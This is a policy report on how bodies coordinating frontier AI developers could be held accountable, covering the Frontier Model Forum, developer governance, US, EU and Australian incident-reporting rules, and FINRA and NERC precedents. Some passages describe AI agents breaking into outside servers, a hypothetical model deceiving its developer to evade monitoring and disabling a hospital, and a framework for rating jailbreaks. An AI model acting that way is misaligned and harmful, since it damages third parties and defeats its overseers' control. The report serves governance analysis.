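# Accountability in bodies that coordinate frontier AI developers

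## What a coordinating body of AI developers is and to whom it answers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investment, have different owners, and are not placed under a common authority by any treaty. A coordinating body is an organisation through which several such developers agree on common practices, check that members follow them, or enforce them. The practices might cover how to test a model before release or whom to warn when a model breaks out of its test environment. Some coordinating bodies have a permanent staff, called the coordinating office, led by one executive. Developers have also coordinated without an organisation, through a declaration with a list of supporters.

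A coordinating office that isn't based on a treaty needs another source of authority, and its executive has to answer to someone. It is hard to decide who that should be, because the obvious candidates are the companies the office is supposed to check.

### Why rivals might coordinate

Suppose a developer finishes a model, suspects that it could help attackers break into hospitals, and holds it back for three months of extra testing. The developer alone loses revenue and customers, and perhaps researchers, while everyone benefits from the delay, including its competitors. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the second month, the public is hardly safer than it would have been without the delay. If developers agree that they will all wait, none of them loses ground to another developer in the agreement.

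In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They were particularly worried that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that growth, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

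Amodei followed in September with an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers backed it, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. On 1 December, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) described new public calls from both companies.

*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites analysts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, just when they needed new capital before listing their shares. These critics could be right even if a company loses by being cautious alone, because it can also gain by writing the rules for everyone. If they are even partly right, a body that answers only to its members is a poor safeguard.

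The pressure is also not absolute. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and its representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. So a developer can stop alone, at least for a while. Some people in the industry reject joint restraint altogether. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued in September that each company is responsible for safe deployment, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). In the White House Accord, which six US companies signed on 29 September, each company likewise promises to police itself. The promise has no legal backing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*.

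### Bodies, offices and sources of authority

A coordinating body consists of its members and the rules they have accepted, and its office is the staff who carry out the work. For example, members vote on a testing standard as the body, while an employee who reads a developer's test results and asks for the missing ones is acting for the office. Members have rival interests and may vote accordingly, but the office has to treat them alike. The body and its office are easy to confuse, and anyone who wants to complain about a decision needs to know which of them made it.

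The authority of either can come from a treaty, a statute or a contract.

A treaty binds states, which then impose its terms on the companies under their jurisdiction. No such treaty exists for frontier AI. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a statement, endorsed by 22 political leaders, asking United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds. The Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States and China did not sign it.

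A legislature can pass a statute giving an agency power over companies in its jurisdiction, whether or not they agree, but that power is weaker abroad. A contract can bind companies in different countries, but only those that sign it, and only to the terms they accept. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would presumably have to rest on such contracts. Governments also have their own bodies, such as the Super Intelligence Force, a US task force whose first meeting Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

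The source of a coordinating body's authority largely determines who can hold it to account. States can question a body they created by treaty, and legislatures and courts can question one based on statute. If the body is based on a contract, its overseers by default are the parties and whatever court hears their disputes. Anyone else can oversee it only if the contract gives them that right.

### What accountability requires

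In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", or overseer. The actor must explain and defend its actions to the overseer, which can ask questions and judge the answers. That judgement can have consequences for the actor. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, which often treats accountability as a synonym for good behaviour, and it allows an observer to check whether accountability exists.

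Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that an actor who cannot be sanctioned is merely providing information, though the sanction need not actually be imposed. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress, and because overseers sometimes reward. Consequences can be fines, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. They may also come from a third party. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot stop it, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency.

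Bovens's account leaves some room for an office with weak powers. An office that cannot fine a developer might still hold the developer to account by passing its findings to a regulator or a large customer who can act on them. Bovens also allows for obligations that an actor has taken on voluntarily, so the lack of a treaty does not by itself rule out accountability.

His definition distinguishes accountability from transparency, participation and control. Publishing a safety report is transparency, and it becomes part of accountability only if a particular overseer scrutinises the report and can demand answers. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, whereas accountability concerns conduct that has already happened. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and subsidies, which can steer a company without anyone having to explain anything.

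Applied to a coordinating office, the definition yields a chain of three links:

- **Developers answer to the office.** They report on their tests, incidents and safeguards, the staff ask questions, and a bad answer has some cost, such as a critical public finding or the loss of membership.
- **The executive answers for the office.** Decisions in any organisation cross many desks, and outsiders struggle to tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the highest official responsible towards the outside world and let that official deal with subordinates internally.
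- **The office answers to its overseers.** They question the executive about how the office used its powers, and they can overrule or dismiss.

Bovens points out that punishing the one accountable executive for a subordinate's mistake raises moral objections. Judging each official by his or her own contribution is fairer, but it requires an overseer who can reconstruct what happened inside the organisation. Outsiders would find that especially difficult in an office that handles developers' secrets, which is a practical argument for holding one executive accountable. Having several overseers creates another difficulty, known as the problem of many eyes. Governments, courts, member companies and the public apply different criteria and may reach opposite verdicts on the same decision.

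In a parliamentary democracy, civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters. The minister and members of parliament both give and receive accounts, while civil servants only give them and voters only receive them. A coordinating office belongs in the middle of such a chain, so it needs to answer to someone who does not also answer to it.

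### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron convened. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (NTV, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil-society groups, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list does not include Britain and Japan, which took part in the meeting, or the governments of the United States and China. It also does not include Google and Meta, whose absence BetaKit singled out.

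According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers agreed to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, build mechanisms for interrupting them, and strengthen internal supervision. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

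The Call has no overseer. Libnanews (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions regime, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The repository would make developers more transparent, and independent evaluators could ask them hard questions. But if a developer releases a model that did badly in an evaluation, no one is responsible for demanding an explanation.

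The Dumfries House Principles are even looser. King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions that produced ten principles. The National reported that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The companies helped draft the text and, according to a BBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker, agreed to it, but none formally signed. The principles are not enforced and impose no duty to report.

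*AI leaders get behind AI principles* (IT-Online, 2026) describes the drafters' aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people might judge their choices. One principle holds that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which leaves open who would work out the proportions. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers now had to put them into practice, starting with clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

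Declarations like these can still provide a little accountability. A journalist or a legislator can compare a company's conduct with its words, and any resulting embarrassment would count as a consequence in Bovens's sense. This works better with the Paris Call, because the companies signed it and its promises are specific enough for others to tell when a company breaks them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

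Unlike the declarations, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has members, money, staff and a director. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 with a joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, on Google's blog. That October they appointed Chris Meserole, who had directed an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, as its first executive director. Together with philanthropic partners, they also committed over $10 million to a fund for independent safety research. The FMF reported both in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The latest available list, the FMF's *Membership* page of June 2025, has the same six companies and does not include Elon Musk's xAI.

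An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) must publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, commit to at least three years of financial support, and show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", though the company itself decides whether to delay. For membership purposes, the FMF counts a model as "frontier" if, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The FMF chose this definition to admit more than the one or two companies leading at any given time.

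The FMF's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The FMF does not lobby. Neither that page nor the membership page mentions a power to inspect members, give them orders or penalise them. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse*, written around the time the FMF was founded, called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules.

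That judgement still looks right about enforcement, but it no longer describes the FMF's output as well. The FMF's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs between October 2023 and July 2026, five technical reports, and an information-sharing agreement of March 2025. Its recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* gives developers a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capability it unlocks, how easy it is for an attacker to use, and how easy it is to discover. Without a shared method, two companies might rank the same flaw differently and fix the wrong flaws first. Executives from five of the six members, all but Meta, praised the framework in the announcement, and outsiders could comment until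 21 December 2026. The announcement does not oblige members to fix or report a jailbreak at any score.

The FMF is strongest on the middle of the three links, because its office has a publicly known leader, executive director Meserole. Developers answer to the office mainly when they apply. The office in turn answers to an operating board of the members' own representatives, and members' fees fund its work. The companies therefore oversee the office that they are supposed to answer to. If Meserole criticised a member in public, he would be criticising a company that helps oversee and fund his office. This may be tolerable, even useful, for a body that writes guidance, since companies probably talk more freely to an office they control. But it would be a serious defect in a body that had to judge whether a member broke its word.

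In 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised an advisory board of outsiders with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, and the FMF still announced one on its website in September 2024. Two years later it mentioned only the operating board on the same page. Advisers could not have dismissed the director or overruled the members, but they could have asked him questions that no member had an incentive to ask.

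## How the developers' mandates and regulators differ

A coordinating office has to treat its members alike, even though their founders gave them different purposes, different people can replace their directors, and each company answers to its own mix of governments.

### Who controls each developer

The directors of an ordinary US corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. Anthropic announced its trust in 2023 and listed its shares in November 2026.

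| Developer | Who controls it | Legal purpose | To whom its directors owe duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the operating company's directors | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The company and its shareholders, with the balancing duty; on safety and security, directors may consider only the mission |
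| Anthropic | Under arrangements that predate the listing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | The company and its shareholders, with the balancing duty |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of Alphabet's votes | Ordinary for-profit purpose | Alphabet's directors: Alphabet and its shareholders |
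| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Ordinary for-profit purpose | Meta and its shareholders |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, acquired it in February 2026 | Ordinary for-profit purpose; xAI had earlier given up benefit-corporation status | SpaceX's directors: SpaceX and its shareholders |

Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests. In Bovens's terms, humanity is therefore these companies' beneficiary but not their overseer. To sue, shareholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a suit much easier to bring, since 2% of the company is worth billions.

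Suppose the office asks every member to hold back a model for three months. OpenAI's directors could agree on grounds of safety alone, because Delaware's attorney general made the mission-only rule a condition of the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic's directors would have to weigh the delay against the shareholders' losses. The directors of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would have to present it as good for the company. That isn't very hard when the alternative might be a disaster blamed on the company, and courts rarely second-guess directors' business judgement. A mission can also be a reason to move faster, since a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may conclude that humanity is better off if it stays ahead.

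The purpose clause probably matters less to the office than who can replace the board. Zuckerberg or Musk can commit a company or withdraw it more or less alone. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the office would also need to know what the foundation or the trust thinks.

New laws in New York and Illinois will give outsiders only limited help with this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's RAISE Act, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its ownership. A private company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, but a publicly traded one must list only those with at least 50%. If "interest" in the act means a share of the equity, a developer need not list a founder who has a small stake but most of the votes, or a trust that elects directors.

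### Duties in the United States

The three main state laws regulate developers according to their size, whatever their purpose. In each, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small laboratory in a group with revenue above that threshold also qualifies.

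The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage because a model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The framework must cover how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

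The developer must then comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This is useful to a coordinating office because the framework has to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and a developer might write the office's standards into it. California could then enforce what had been a promise to a private body. The developer can rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

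New York and Illinois largely copied California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the amendment Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought some key definitions into line with California's. But it kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services rulemaking power. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

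Congress could still override or supplement all this, but Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that the federal bills on mandatory safeguards had not yet become law.

### Duties in the European Union and Australia

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice sets out the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regarded the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

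The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show by other appropriate means that they comply with the act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models or have them recalled. In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The act still requires Meta to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Meta did not commit to the code's deadlines.

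A developer may eventually have to file an additional report when its model is part of a high-risk AI system, such as some medical devices. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers those systems, keeps this duty separate from the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

Australia has a plan to regulate frontier AI developers but no bill. On 10 November 2026, the government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists what the government has yet to settle,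 including the definition of a frontier company, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, the size of the penalties, and whether directors would be personally liable. Also on 10 November, the government accepted a review, prompted by an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health website, that recommended considering mandatory reports of misaligned behaviour. Australian incident reports may therefore cover more than American ones.

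| Regime | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
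| EU AI Act, with the deadlines in its code | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Australia's plan | Australian government | Undecided | Undecided |

### Three ways to reconcile the rules

The least ambitious approach is a common minimum, in which the office requires only what all of the members' regulators already require. This would work well for safety frameworks in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of the three state laws as substantially the same, so the office could issue one template for members to use in all three states.

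But the overlap between legal requirements shrinks with every new regime. A report filed on day 15 meets California's deadline but misses New York's by twelve days. A country with no rules would reduce the overlap to nothing. The office can avoid this by having members agree on their own minimum standard, stricter than the legal overlap, that applies even where no law does. Companies would still have to follow any stricter law.

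Alternatively, everyone could follow the strictest applicable rule. Engineers would like having one reporting trigger and one deadline, but a rule can be strict in several ways. New York has a shorter deadline than the EU code for a cyberattack, but it requires much less information and covers far fewer events. If the office combined the toughest element of each, members would have to file a report as long as the EU's within 72 hours for every type of incident the EU code covers. No legislature has asked for that, and the reports would probably be hurried and thin. Some rules also can't be ranked by strictness. The EU code has companies redact their reports where other EU law requires it, so adding information doesn't always make a report more compliant.

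The strictest-rule approach also weakens accountability. New York's new office may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. If the coordinating body had promised to follow the strictest rule everywhere, a decision in New York would change the obligations of a member in Paris, and the accountable executive would have to defend a rule that neither the executive nor the members had chosen.

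Recognition means treating compliance with one regime as compliance with another, and all three states already have a limited version. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as compliant while it does so. Breaking the federal standard then violates California law. New York allows the same but requires developers to send it a copy of each report when they report to federal authorities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that Illinois's version is broader because the federal standard must also match the state's requirements on assessing catastrophic risk and on independent audits.

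These provisions recognise only federal rules, not the EU code or a private office's standards, so a developer that has filed in New York can't use them to make California accept the same report. However, a federal "guidance document" seems to count even if it isn't binding, so a federal agency could publish the office's incident-reporting standard as guidance and the states could then designate it. In Europe, a developer could offer the office's standard as its "other appropriate means" of complying, but the Commission would decide whether it was good enough.

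The office has more freedom over its own rules. It could accept a New York filing as proof that a member has met the office's reporting requirement, which would save the member a second report. It would then have to judge which governments' rules are good enough. If it accepted a weak regime, members would have a reason to rely on that regime, and if it rejected one, it would be telling a government that its law is inadequate.

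### Reporting a break-in in three places

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer's model, on sale in California, New York and the EU, is doing a routine coding task. It finds a flaw in an outside company's server, breaks in and copies files. Customers in all three places lose service for a day. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars.

Most people would call this a serious safety incident. But California and New York share a definition of a "critical safety incident" that covers only four kinds of event:

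- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

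The break-in probably fits none of them, because the outside server held no model weights, nobody was injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The victims' location doesn't matter, because New York's act covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, wherever the harm occurs.

The answer would change if the model had disguised its activity to evade the developer's monitoring. The developer would then have to decide whether this deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and two companies could easily decide differently on the same facts. The test exemption is also hard to apply here, because a test designed to elicit hacking isn't necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer.

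The EU code is broader on this point. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of the link is enough. So the plain break-in most likely requires a report in Europe and none in either state. (A model that the developer had never released in Europe would be a harder case, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market.)

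| What happened | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in without deception or injury | Probably no report | Probably no report | Within 5 days |
| Break-in plus deception that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 5 days |
| Developer loses control; the model permanently disables a hospital's systems, injures patients and leaves others in imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours; the usual report within 15 days | A suitable authority within 24 hours; the usual report within 72 hours | Within 2 days |

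The 24-hour duty applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, which leaves an odd gap. If the model in the hospital case had disabled the hospital without deceiving anyone, and no patient had yet been harmed, the imminent danger alone would apparently not trigger the duty.

The deadlines also run from different moments. California's runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. In the EU, the five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after it learns of the break-in.

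California and New York require an incident report to include four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, a first report has seven parts, including the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

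The office could standardise most of the work that comes before a filing. It could design a single incident record that includes everything any of the regulators asks for, with separate times for when staff noticed the event, when they suspected the model and when they concluded that the event was reportable. It could also write a common test for whether deception raises catastrophic risk. Members could agree to tell the office within 72 hours about any break-in by a model, whether or not it caused injury. This would go beyond what the law requires, and in this case the office would learn of an incident that two of the three regulators might never hear about.

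Each company would still have to make its own legal judgement and decide what to withhold as a trade secret. A member might let the office transmit its reports, but the reporting duties and penalties fall on the developer. In both states, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith. A badly worded shared template could therefore expose several members to liability at once.

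The office can't count on regulators for copies of incident reports, either. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's law provides for sharing them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's provides for sharing them with other governmental entities. Neither list includes a private office, so it will see the reports only if its members have agreed to send them.

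## Where an office gets its authority without a treaty

A member's promise to send its incident reports to a private office is a contract. Contracts are the easiest authority for a coordinating body to obtain because only its members have to agree, but members can also leave them. A statute can prevent this by making membership compulsory. Without a statute, a government that brings the developers together, or a customer or insurer that they depend on, can put pressure on those that refuse.

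### Membership contracts

Members can grant the office almost any power over themselves by contract. A contract might give staff the right to read test results, visit sites, publish findings or take a dispute to arbitrators. Arbitration suits a body with members in several countries because more than 170 states have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitral awards. The convention is a treaty, but it already covers commercial disputes in general, so developers could use it without a new agreement between governments.

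A developer that refuses to join has no obligations to the office. A member can leave on whatever terms the contract sets, and those terms largely determine how firmly its other promises bind it. Suppose the office can ask members to hold back a dangerous model for three months, and members can resign with 30 days' notice. A developer that dislikes the request can give notice the same day and release the model in the second month. To prevent this, the notice period has to be longer than the longest delay the office can ask for, or the duty to delay has to continue after resignation.

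Members could also pay a deposit that they forfeit if they break a promise. But US courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it reasonably estimates the loss rather than punishing the breach, and it is hard to estimate what competitors lose when one developer releases a model early. A court or arbitrator could instead order the developer to keep its promise. The order would have to come before the release, at least for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Since the parties are competitors, antitrust law may also rule out some of these terms.

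### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to regulate its own members, often under a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA.

Membership in FINRA's predecessor was voluntary. A 1938 law let brokers form associations under SEC supervision, and members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. From the 1960s, the SEC directly regulated brokers who stayed out. Congress ended that option in 1983 and required nearly every firm that deals with the public to join an association. A firm that leaves FINRA today, or that FINRA expels, therefore has to give up most of its business.

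The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can add to or delete from them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also sanction FINRA for failing to do its job.

This supervision is partly a constitutional requirement. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control of how the body uses it. Courts disagree about how much control is enough.

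*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned FINRA's power to expel its members. A FINRA panel ordered that Alpine, a broker in Utah, be expelled for misusing customers' funds and securities, and ordered it to stop the misuse. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA accused it of disobeying the order to stop and opened a fast-track case that could have led to its immediate expulsion. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. The majority thought Alpine would probably win its nondelegation claim on this point, since immediate expulsion could destroy the firm before any government official had looked at the case. But the court let the fast-track case continue, and because it was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, it didn't settle whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional.

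The horse-racing cases dealt in more detail with a private body's power to make and enforce rules. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and track safety, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the scheme down in 2022 because the FTC could only check whether the authority's rules were consistent with the statute. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change the rules. The New Orleans court then accepted the rulemaking but in 2024 rejected the enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate and charge people without the FTC's supervision. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of its recent decision upholding a telecoms subsidy fund that a private company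 helps to run.

A statute for an AI office could avoid most of this trouble by giving a government agency the same powers over the office that the SEC has over FINRA. The agency would approve the office's rules and review serious penalties before they took effect, and it could rewrite the rules or enforce them itself. Prior review could be too slow for AI, because the office might need to stop a release within hours. *Alpine* concerned expulsion, and a court might well let the office impose a short delay without prior review, since the developer would stay in business. Even so, it would be safer for the agency to issue emergency orders itself on the office's advice.

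This kind of control is also in tension with the independence that makes a private body attractive. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a supervised AI body in April, argues that independence now has to come from the body's own board. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the directors of a private non-profit. Yet if the agency must be able to rewrite the board's rules, a president who controls the agency can still get the rules he wants. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to particular subjects, require it to take public comment and give reasons, and let courts review disputes. These limits seem sensible, but each also weakens the agency's control, and the New Orleans court, at least, could object to that.

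### NERC before and after the 2003 blackout

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) shows what a statute adds to an existing body. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, and for almost forty years its reliability standards were voluntary. In the late 1990s, expert panels warned that voluntary standards would not survive competition in electricity markets and recommended making them mandatory, but Congress passed none of the bills it considered.

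On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility had let grow too tall. A software failure had disabled the alarms in its control room, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The outages spread, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force found that several organisations had violated NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

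Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as the official standards body in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. A utility can't avoid the standards by leaving NERC, because they apply to everyone who owns, operates or uses the main grid.

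Binding rules came almost four years after the blackout, even though the standards, the staff and the expert recommendations already existed. AI may already have had its own warning in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, as Broadband Breakfast recounted in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At NERC's pace, binding AI rules would follow in spring 2030. Still, NERC's voluntary work helped Congress make the standards binding fairly quickly, because engineers had already written them. A voluntary AI body could leave a legislature similar material.

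NERC was slow to write new standards even after its standards became mandatory. After a cold spell cut power in Texas in 2011, NERC and FERC staff recommended that generators prepare their equipment for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards only after a worse cold spell in 2021 left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without power and killed over 200 people. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter but can't write one itself. The Texan case is a good argument for Thomas's proposal to give the AI agency both FERC's power to demand a rule by a deadline and the SEC's power to write the rule itself if the response is inadequate.

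NERC is also a useful precedent for an office that has to work across borders. Most Canadian provinces have made its standards binding under their own laws. So one private body writes the rules for a grid in two countries, and each government decides separately whether to enforce them. An AI office could start this way with two or three willing governments.

### The power to convene

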